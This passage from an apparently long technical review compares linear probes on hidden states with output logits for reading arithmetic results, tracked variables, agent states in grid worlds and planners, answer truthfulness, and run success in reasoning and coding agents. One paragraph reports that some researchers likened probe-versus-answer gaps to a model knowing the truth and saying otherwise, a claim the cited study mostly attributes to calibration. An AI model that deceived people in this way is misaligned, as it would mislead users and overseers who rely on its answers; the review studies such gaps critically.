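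For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe identified B with 99.7% accuracy before the model began writing its reasoning, but A with only 54.7%. B needs one calculation, while A needs two. The probe for A first passed 90% after the model had written "B = 5" and before it wrote "A = 6". In eight of nine models, a probe could identify B with more than 90% accuracy before the reasoning began, but it could not identify A that accurately in any of them.

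These probes are unlikely to be computing the result from the separate digits. Some problems use subtraction, so a larger second number can raise or lower the result, depending on the sign. No fixed set of weights on the two digits and the sign can get all such cases right.

The study gives good evidence about when a value becomes readable, but little about whether a probe beats the output. The models solved nearly all the problems, so there were few errors on which to compare the two. The logits are also a poor place to look for B before the reasoning begins, because the next token starts an equation.

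*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that carries out its intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of words. In a two-step calculation, a linear probe could read the intermediate value throughout those steps, and the logit lens, which reads hidden vectors through the output matrix, gave a consistent result.

### The model's own layers as a rival

The remaining layers of a network can do more with a hidden state than the output matrix can. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared these layers with a probe on short Python programs whose result is a single digit. They took the hidden state at the end of the prompt after each layer and inserted it at the same layer in a second prompt, which contained the question without the code. The remaining layers then had to produce the answer from that state. Chen and colleagues subtracted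 the logits the model gives for the second prompt without the inserted state, to correct for bias toward certain digits.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first gave the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before both methods were right at the same layer. That gap is about 38% of the network's depth. Across the 16 models tested, it ranged from 24% to 42%.

Part of such a gap can come from luck, because a probe that guesses among ten digits gets another chance to be right at each layer. With ten independent guesses, it would have a 65% chance of being right at least once. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Chen and colleagues report that their main findings hold when they require correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

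The result shows that a probe can read an answer in a form that the rest of the network can't yet use, at least without access to the code. The final logits may still contain the answer, because the network could convert it into a usable form by then.

### Variables, boxes and real code

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried their method on four kinds of program or object state. In the most successful test, six models had to track a variable's value through a Python program. When the model answered wrong, the probe found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the present-set baseline predicts. It picked the right value 5.5 times as often as it picked the most recent value.

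But the probe did no better than the logits on any of the six models. Between 29% and 41% of the values it recovered were the model's second choice. This is the clearest reason not to treat a probe that is more accurate than the model's answer as evidence of information hidden from the output.

The warning has limits, because Ravulapalli and Chadha don't explain how they scored the logits. They may have used the runner-up, a confidence measure or a trained decoder, and the result would mean something different in each case. The present-set baseline is also an odd choice here, since it assumes that the prompt contains the candidate values, while they describe the right value as absent from the text.

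The *executed code* test used solutions from two collections of programming problems, which were run to record the final value of a variable. Four code models predicted this value with 70% to 75% accuracy. The probe beat the 10% expected from guessing among all the values in the vocabulary, and for three models it exceeded the target of twice that rate. But each prompt contained only about three candidate values, and a guess among those is right about 31% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 0.9 to 1.2 times that rate, and was not clearly different from it for any of the four models.

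Box tracking shows more directly that a probe may be reading the state given in the prompt rather than the updated state. The prompt states what is in each box and then describes changes. The probe identified the original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy and the current contents with 0% to 29%. The beaker study described earlier also found the stated value easier to read than the updated one.

The last test used CRUXEval-O, where the model sees a short Python function and an input and has to predict the output. The probe read the given input at 12.7 to 16.0 times the chance rate and the computed output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no advantage for the probe on any of four models, but each model made only 7 to 12 errors, fewer than the minimum of 40 they had set in advance, so this test can't settle whether such an advantage exists.

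### What each probe had to beat

The studies differ so much in their baselines that it makes sense to group them by the probe's rival:

| Rival | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | Repeated words, objects in pictures, repeated actions | Probe ahead where the models fail |
| The model's answer to a different prompt | Comparing numbers | Probe ahead by 29 to 48 points |
| The model's answer, on a set chosen to be half wrong | Three-digit sums | Probe ahead, but the size of the lead has no clear meaning |
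| The model's answer, with too few errors | Variables during reasoning, CRUXEval-O | No useful comparison |
| Values stated in the prompt | Executed code, boxes | No clear sign of a computed value |
| The model's remaining layers | Short Python programs | Probe succeeds at an earlier layer |
| The YES-minus-NO margin | The ant on a grid | Probe ahead by 0.12 AUROC on short paths |
| Logits, with no stated scoring method | Tracked Python variables | Probe never ahead |

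No task in the table is reported to have a decoder trained on the candidate logits. The exercise videos would be a good place to add one, because the models make thousands of errors there and each count from "one" to "twenty" can be written as a single token. The decoder would need only 420 parameters, so the 1,000 labelled clips used for the probe should be enough to train it.

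## What do probes show about the states that agents act on?

An agent in a grid world outputs a move (up, down, left or right), so none of its logits stands for a task state such as "the door is open". The logits reflect the state only as far as it affects the choice of move, so a probe may well identify the door's status better than they do. The state also changes at every step, often because of the agent's own last action.

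A wrong action is harder to interpret than a wrong answer. An agent that walks into a locked door may have misread the door as open (a wrong state), pursued something the task never asked for (a wrong goal), or had the state and goal right and still picked the wrong move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives an example that looks like a wrong goal. In grids with a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

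### A grid with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They had gpt-oss-20b play 200 games, 3,194 decisions in total, on one fixed 9 × 9 layout where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, but not the earlier moves. The model writes its reasoning and then chooses one of four moves.

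The probes read the last three tokens of the prompt or the last three tokens of the reasoning. The probes for key and door were linear, and the one for position was a small neural network. On states that were absent from the training data, the results were:

| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
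| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position, at most one step off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Position, at most two steps off | 99.0% | 83.5% |

The perfect score for the key shows little because the prompt states the answer. An open door also has its own symbol in the grid. Position is a better test because the model has to locate one letter among the 39 squares where the agent can stand, and a random guess would be right 2.6% of the time.

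The drop after reasoning may occur because the last tokens of the reasoning hold other information. It doesn't show that the model lost track of the state, since the grid is still in the prompt and the network can draw on it at any later token. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* found a shift like this in the same model, where hidden states before reasoning carried broad spatial cues and plans several moves ahead, while those after it were more focused on the next move.

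### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues then asked whether the agent's move made sense given the state that the probes decoded. They treat the probes' probabilities as the agent's *belief* and define the *belief-action gap* as

R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here a is the move the agent made, g(s, a) is the value of the state reached by making move a from state s, and E is the average over possible states, weighted by the belief. The gap is the expected value the agent gave up by not making the best single move under its own belief.

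Suppose the probes put the agent on square P with a probability of 0.8 and on square Q with a probability of 0.2, and only two moves matter:

| Move | Value from P | Value from Q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. An agent that knew its square would go up from P and right from Q, for an expected value of 2.8. Knowing the state would therefore add another 0.4.

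Okcu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the values from the agent's moves, rather than taking them from the game's rewards. They modeled each state's value as a weighted sum of the entries of its average hidden state, then chose the weights that made the agent's actual moves most probable. They did this separately for moves the model made after reasoning and moves they forced it to make straight from the prompt.

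| Decisions | Gap before reasoning | Gap after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| 2,465 where every probe was right both times | 0.514 | 0.288 |
| 762 in states absent from the probes' training data | 0.316 | 0.199 |

The average value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314 over the same interval. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the moves more consistent with the belief without making the belief sharper.

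The gap may have shrunk only because the moves after reasoning were more regular, which would make the inferred values fit them better even if the link between belief and move had not changed. On new states, those values predicted 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The weak fit before reasoning also makes it hard to say whether a large gap reflects an inconsistent agent or a poor estimate of what it prefers.

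Most of the 2,465 decisions in the table's second row are ones the probes were trained on, so that row doesn't rule out wrong states as the cause of the gap. On new states, the position probe was right only 13.1% of the time after reasoning, so at most about 100 of the 762 decisions in the last row can be among the 2,465.

In a separate experiment with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the best moves instead of the agent's own. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0% with the same hidden states. They take this as a sign that the hidden states support good decisions better than the agent's behaviour suggests. However, the agent's moves are randomly sampled, so they are harder to predict from any input than the best moves, which follow a fixed rule.

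### Asking the agent, and forcing a move

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about the state directly, for example whether the square to its left was a wall. They asked each question in a separate run on the same grid, so the model could work out an answer that had played no part in its move. On 33 states from a set of failures, the model was right about neighbouring walls 93.9% of the time and about whether the key was next to it 67.4% of the time. Taking the most common of ten answers raised both figures to 97.0%. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked.

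These scores can't be compared directly with the probe scores, because Okcu and colleagues did not score the probes and the model's reports on matched trials, except in one check on 15 states. In that check, the model answered all 60 questions about neighbouring walls correctly, while the probes got 51 right before reasoning and 53 after it. This result favours asking the model over probing it, but the check covered very few states and did not test position, key or door.

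To see when the agent settles on a move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, added text that forced an immediate answer, and converted the logits of the four moves into probabilities. Across 1,276 decisions, the probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Logits read only after the reasoning would not show this progression, because by then the probability of the chosen move is close to 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* therefore estimates the agent's uncertainty from repeated runs instead.

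The logits also appear to have an offset towards moving right, like the lean towards YES in the logic trials. Before any reasoning, the model gave the move it would eventually choose a probability of 0.66 if that move was to the right, but only 0.14 if it was up or down.

The agent's reports rarely changed when its preferred move did, which suggests that misread states did not cause most wrong moves. In a smaller set of 46 decisions, the preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those changes (2.1%) did a report also go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, every report stayed right. But the reports covered only the four neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so they would not reveal a mistake about the agent's position or the route to the goal.

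The reports added some predictive information to the move logits. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict whether a best move would give way to a worse one within the next three sentences. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guesses equals the share of positive cases, here 0.066. A predictor that used the progress of the reasoning and the probabilities of the four moves scored 0.273, and adding the reports raised this to 0.334 (the 95% interval for the gain is 0.014 to 0.123). They did not run the same test with probes or train a classifier to recover the state from the four move logits, so the study doesn't show whether activations hold more information about the state than the move logits do. Its edits to the activations gave little control over the move (discussed in a later section).

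### The right facts and the wrong action

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) looked for the same split between state and action on a much larger scale, using only questions. It tested 17 fast decision systems, which choose from a list of options in one pass without writing reasoning, and, for comparison, the reasoning model GPT-6.1.

Many of the states come from ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The model receives the goal, every action so far with its result, and all the permitted next actions, of which there may be 31. One question is about which action to take next. The others are about where the agent is, what it is holding, whether its last action succeeded and which parts of the goal are complete. The model answers each question without access to its other answers.

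This table gives the share of states with each outcome, across 19,663 states from households, games, customer service and other settings. JEV is a commercial decision system, while Kev-9B and Gemma-4-31B are open models:

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | Some fact wrong, action right | Some fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% |
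| JEV | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose a wrong action. In the household states alone, the range was 68% to 82%.

Those percentages are high mainly because these systems usually get the facts right, not because reading the state hardly matters. JEV answered every factual question correctly in 83.3% of states. If its reading and its actions had been unrelated, 83.3% of its wrong actions would have come with correct facts, but only 73.1% did. JEV chose a wrong action in 21% of the states where it had every fact right and in 38% of those where it had at least one wrong.

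Li and colleagues used the simulators to replay the actions that had been marked wrong, and found that between 5% and 42% were as good as the listed answer, depending on the system and the simulator.

A wrong action after correct answers also doesn't prove that the decision failed, because the questions may have missed a fact that mattered. Two household states can match in the agent's location, what it holds and its last result, but differ in which cupboards it has already searched. Li and colleagues therefore call a set of questions *sufficient* only if, for each set of answers, at least one action is right in all the states that share those answers. Checking the states two at a time isn't enough, because every pair can share a right action even when the whole group doesn't, as when the right actions are A or B in one state, B or C in another, and A or C in a third.

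They then generated 1,200 states that meet this condition. Each has an ordered list of four rules, and the system must apply the first rule whose condition holds. A history of events establishes which conditions hold, along with some irrelevant facts. The share of right actions was:

| System | From the history | From a list of facts alone | From the history plus its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
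| JEV | 79.1% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 100.0% | 93.1% |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B could read the facts and apply the rules, but they often failed to do both at once. In half of its 251 errors, JEV skipped an earlier rule in favour of a later one that also applied, and in most of the others it acted on an irrelevant fact. These errors are good evidence of a failure to connect state and action. GPT-6.1, by contrast, had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so its own answers repeated its misreadings and didn't help.

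On 644 real household states, JEV chose a correct action 71.6% of the time. Adding the relevant facts to the prompt raised this by 5.3 points, while adding the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to its destination, raised it by 16.3. Li and colleagues conclude that JEV's remaining errors on these states are mostly failures of planning. But the comparison favours the sub-goal, because they derived it from the list of correct actions and it therefore reveals part of the answer. A model also doesn't need to name the listed sub-goal to choose a correct action. GPT-6.1 named it in only 35.2% of states but chose a correct action in 95.3%.

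All of this evidence comes from asking the model questions, so it can't show what the hidden states contain. But it suggests that someone who only wants to know an agent's state can often learn it by asking the model a separate question, without access to activations.

A probe could in principle read the goal as well as the state. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict the moves of expert agents that visit coloured squares in a set order. The training data never named the next target, but a linear probe could decode it, with higher confidence as the expert's moves made the target clearer. These networks are not language models, and the probe read the goal of the expert being imitated, so the result doesn't show that a probe could detect when an agent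 is pursuing a wrong goal of its own.

### Planners that write valid plans

In the grid and the household, the prompt supplied the state or a history of events. A model that writes a whole plan at once must track the effects of its own earlier actions. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on plans for two classic problems. In Blocksworld, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Logistics, an aeroplane moves packages between cities. The model receives the starting state and the goal, then writes a list of actions.

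They cut each plan at a random step and added each possible next action in turn, valid or not. Picking up a block, for example, is invalid if another block is on top of it. A logistic regression probe at each layer took the average hidden state over the added action's tokens and predicted whether the action was valid.

Invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the examples, so accuracy would be misleading. Emami and colleagues used the F1 score instead:

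F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of actions the probe labels valid that are valid, and recall, the share of valid actions it identifies. Suppose 8 of 100 actions are valid. A probe that always predicts "invalid" is 92% accurate but has an F1 score of 0. A probe that identifies 6 of the 8 and wrongly labels 2 others valid is 96% accurate and has an F1 score of 0.75. The real probes reached F1 scores of about 1.0 from the middle layers upwards, whichever kind of plan the model had trained on.

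For the output, they ranked the actions by the average log-probability of their tokens and counted the plans in which every valid action ranked above every invalid one:

| Plans used for training | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 80% | 82% |
| Random valid actions that never return to an earlier state | 36% | 33% |
| Near-optimal plans from a standard solver | 9% | 4% |

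The probe scores and the bottom row measure different things, though Emami and colleagues describe the gap between them as a case of a model holding more information than its output shows. The F1 score gives credit for each action, while the ranking counts a whole plan as a failure if one action is misplaced. The probe also read hidden states after the network had processed the action, whereas each token's log-probability comes from the position before that token.

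More fundamentally, the logits are trained to predict the next action rather than to identify valid ones. A model trained on near-optimal plans should give a low probability to a valid but pointless action. A model trained on random valid actions has to spread probability across all of them, so its log-probabilities come close to measuring validity. Emami and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the pattern in the table. A classifier trained on the log-probabilities with the same labels would be a fairer comparison for the probe.

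The results for individual facts varied much more. With five blocks, Blocksworld has 36 facts, such as whether the arm is empty or whether one particular block is on another. In the models trained on random actions, a probe predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty after the added action. But this depends only on the type of action, since picking up a block always fills the arm and putting one down always empties it. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising the last action, even if the model kept no record of the stacks.

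The probes did worst at identifying which block was on top of which and, in Logistics, where each package was. Emami and colleagues suggest class imbalance as a possible reason. Five blocks give 20 possible facts about one block being on another, but at most four can be true at once, so any one of them is usually false.

The same models wrote valid plans at least 97% of the time on problems like those in training. A model can therefore write valid plans even when linear probes recover only part of the state. It may encode the rest in a form that linear probes can't recover, or it may not need every fact to choose a valid action.

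A probe can also decode whether actions are valid from a model whose plans don't reach the goal. On problems with six blocks, one more than in training, the models trained on random actions still wrote valid plans 72% of the time but never reached the goal. The validity probes still scored well on these larger problems. Emami and colleagues probed only plans in which every action was valid, so their results can't show what the hidden states contain when a planner chooses an invalid action.

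## Can a probe tell better than the logits whether an answer or a run will succeed?

When a model favours a common mistake, probes can be much better than output scores at judging whether an answer is true. On ordinary factual questions, the model's own judgement can be about as good as a probe's. In long reasoning and agent runs, probes mostly detect which problems are hard. Early in a run, they are barely better than chance at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same problem.

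Success, unlike Omar's job, depends on what the model does next. If the model samples its answers, the same hidden state can lead to "sweep" on one attempt and "paint" on the next. If "sweep" comes up 70% of the time, the best possible prediction from that state gives "sweep" a probability of 0.7 on every attempt.

Success also depends on how hard the question is. A model might get 95% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones. A probe that detects only difficulty would then look accurate, even with no information about a particular attempt.

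### Truth probes and uncertain answers

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked why probes for truth tend to be more accurate than a model's answers. They tested two early open models on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with two options (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). The probe read the last layer's hidden state after a question and a proposed answer. They compared it with a logit score, the probability the model gave to each answer.

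| Questions | Model | Model's answer right | Probe right | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare except on CREAK, although some researchers had compared such gaps to deception, as if the model "knew" the truth and said something else. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to better *calibration*, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. GPT-J's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ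 but poorly calibrated on the other two datasets.

The combined score is a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's. It helped most on SciQ, so the model's output contained useful information that the linear probe did not capture.

The gaps are largest on CREAK, but they are also hardest to interpret there. The models' answers were close to chance, which a misplaced threshold could cause, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a threshold. They did fine-tune GPT-2 XL on labelled questions and answers. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Much of the probe's lead on GPT-2 XL may therefore come from being trained on labelled examples.

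### Right answers that the model rarely gives

A more careful comparison comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they collect many possible answers, score each one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that ties get no credit. Because K only compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise it by recognising hard questions.

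One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, where *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
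| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question, used another language model to grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing. They compared the probe with three logit scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

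The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. It beat the best output score by an average of 40% in relative terms, so if that score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% of them correctly. The average lead was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. P(True) was always the best output score, so asking the models to check their answers could still recover much of the information they didn't write.

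A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap, because K depends only on the order of the scores. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores weren't trained at all. Gekhman and colleagues define *hidden knowledge* as an internal score beating every possible score based on the output probabilities, but they tested only three such scores. A classifier trained on the output probabilities would be an obvious fourth one to test.

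On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. This limits the probe's usefulness for choosing among sampled answers, because the right answer may not be among them. Gekhman and colleagues credit Orgad and colleagues with early evidence that a probe can pick the best of 30 samples. With 1,000 samples, the answer with the highest probe score was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Gekhman and colleagues did not report this test for P(True).

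### Popular mistakes

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave models its questions with right and wrong answers already written, and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state to tell the two apart. The rivals were output scores without any training on the labels. One of them, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. The AUROCs were:

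| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe without labels | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Output scores do badly on questions that have a common misconception, because they measure how probable an answer is under the model. If people often write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model may give "Sydney" a high probability and also output "true" when asked whether the claim is correct. Entropy doesn't help either, because it is low whenever the model puts most of its probability on one answer, whether that answer is a fact or a misconception. If the model gives the misconception a higher probability than the truth on half the questions and a lower one on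 the rest, its scores rank right and wrong answers roughly at chance. Reversing the scores would correct the ranking on the first half but make it wrong on the second.

Training on labels doesn't explain all of the probe's lead. The probe without labels, which searches for a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false, reached 0.80 and 0.85 on the two larger models, well above every output score. On GPT-2, it was no better than semantic entropy.

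The probe's lead nearly disappeared on three sets of more ordinary questions, although Cho and colleagues report this comparison only for Qwen2-7B. On SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER (a set of claims to verify), P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95. A simple classifier, which checks whether an answer's hidden state is closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones, scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, the same classifier scored 0.93 and P(True) scored 0.48. The 0.48 conflicts with the 0.64 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but both are far below the probe's score.

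A probe trained on misconceptions may also learn something specific to them. Answer length doesn't seem to be the cue, since a probe given only the length reached 0.54, and the main result held for new paraphrases of the answers. But when Cho and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA probe for Qwen2-7B to the three ordinary datasets, its average AUROC fell to 0.66. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average to 0.905, still slightly below P(True), which needed no labels. Asking the model whether its answer is true looks like the safer choice for new kinds of ordinary questions, while a probe looks better where misconceptions are common and labelled examples are available.

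All these answers came from the datasets, so the results don't show how well the probes would work on text that the models wrote themselves. On that kind of text, visible features such as length and completeness did as well as hidden states, as described in an earlier section.

### Before the answer begins

A probe can also read the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model starts to answer. In open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, such probes trained on trivia could predict whether the models would answer other factual questions correctly too, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. They generalised poorly to questions that require mathematical reasoning.

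When the answer is a single token, like Omar's job, the logit margin is a natural baseline to compare with a probe. A longer answer may start with "The" or "First", and the logits for that token may indicate little about the eventual result.

A question-only probe gives every attempt at the same question the same score. That score can help someone decide whether to use a larger model, but not which of two attempts to trust. A probe that reads the model's reasoning may have the same limit, because a high score may still come from information about the question.

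### Hard problems and bad attempts

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates the problem with an agent that attempted two software tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9.

Ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 82 of these, the two runs are from different tasks, and the predictor orders 81 correctly. The other 18 are ties between runs of the same task, and each counts as half correct. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor can't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

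Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general rule as

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

where λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and its AUROC can't show whether the predictor has any information about the attempt itself.

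Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He predicted each solution's success from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published AUROCs for probes that predict success in reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95.

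He then reconstructed one of those published results, using 128 maths problems with 256 attempts each by a 7-billion-parameter model. A linear probe read the hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning:

| Predictor | Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe after four tokens | All problems pooled | 0.849 |
| Success rate of other attempts | All problems pooled | 0.981 |
| Probe after four tokens | Within each problem | 0.496 |

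The within-problem figure comes from 22 problems with enough failures, and its 95% interval is 0.466 to 0.527. The probe stayed at chance within problems at all ten points Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 after 32 tokens, which suggests that the probe was detecting traces of the question that faded as the model wrote.

A probe trained on many problems might overlook a weak signal about the attempt, because difficulty is much easier to learn. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe, which reached 0.556 after 32 tokens and did slightly worse later. He also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three showed a strong signal. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning.

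None of these comparisons included a logit score. In a separate test on two small models, Bulut combined output measures such as entropy with summaries of the hidden states over the first 512 tokens. A baseline that used only the model's identity and features of the question, including its difficulty, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding these measures gave 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test was too small to rule out a useful gain.

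### Where the reasoning went wrong

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* examined complete reasoning by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At the end of the reasoning, a probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or abandoned a step, reached 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B. The probe's advantage was reliably above zero but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance as evidence that hidden states were worth reading.

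The study then divided wrong answers by whether the model could still have recovered. The researchers cut the reasoning at many points, let the model continue several times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. In other runs, the model had a fair chance until one step ruined it. In the rest, called *near misses*, a new continuation could still succeed from every point tested.

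On the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the ruined runs as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the near misses. It was therefore least reliable on failures where continuing was pointless. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained to predict how often continuations succeed, gave the near misses higher scores than the ruined runs. A probe's confidence isn't a direct measure of how close a run is to success, because it depends on how the probe was trained.

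Finding the step that ruined a run was harder still. The rival here was a rule based only on length:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

L is the number of steps, and f is a fraction fitted on other runs. With f = 0.7 and 21 steps, the rule always picks step 14. The rule does fairly well even though all it uses from a run is its length, because ruinous steps tend to come late. The median is 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B. On the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain a little more information than length.

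The labels may also be too noisy to allow a better result, because each is based on 4 to 16 continuations, usually taken at every second step.

### Coding agents

The most favourable evidence for probes on agents comes from *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026). They ran three coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, with up to ten turns per task. Their *action probe* averages the last layer's hidden states at the end of each action, reduces the average to 64 numbers and applies logistic regression. Their *movement* classifier uses 28 measures of how the hidden states change during the run.

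Both rivals were logit scores trained on the same labels. One was the average probability of the tokens the agent wrote. The other was a classifier on 48 features of how those probabilities changed over the run, which makes it one of the fairest output baselines in this literature. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Tasks | Average probability | 48 probability features | Movement | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
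| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
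| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe beat the 48 features in eight of nine cases, and its average lead across all nine was about 0.06. Against the average probability alone, its lead would have been about 0.21, so most of that lead comes from the choice of output baseline. The table has no margins of error, and the Bash results come from only about 200 tasks.

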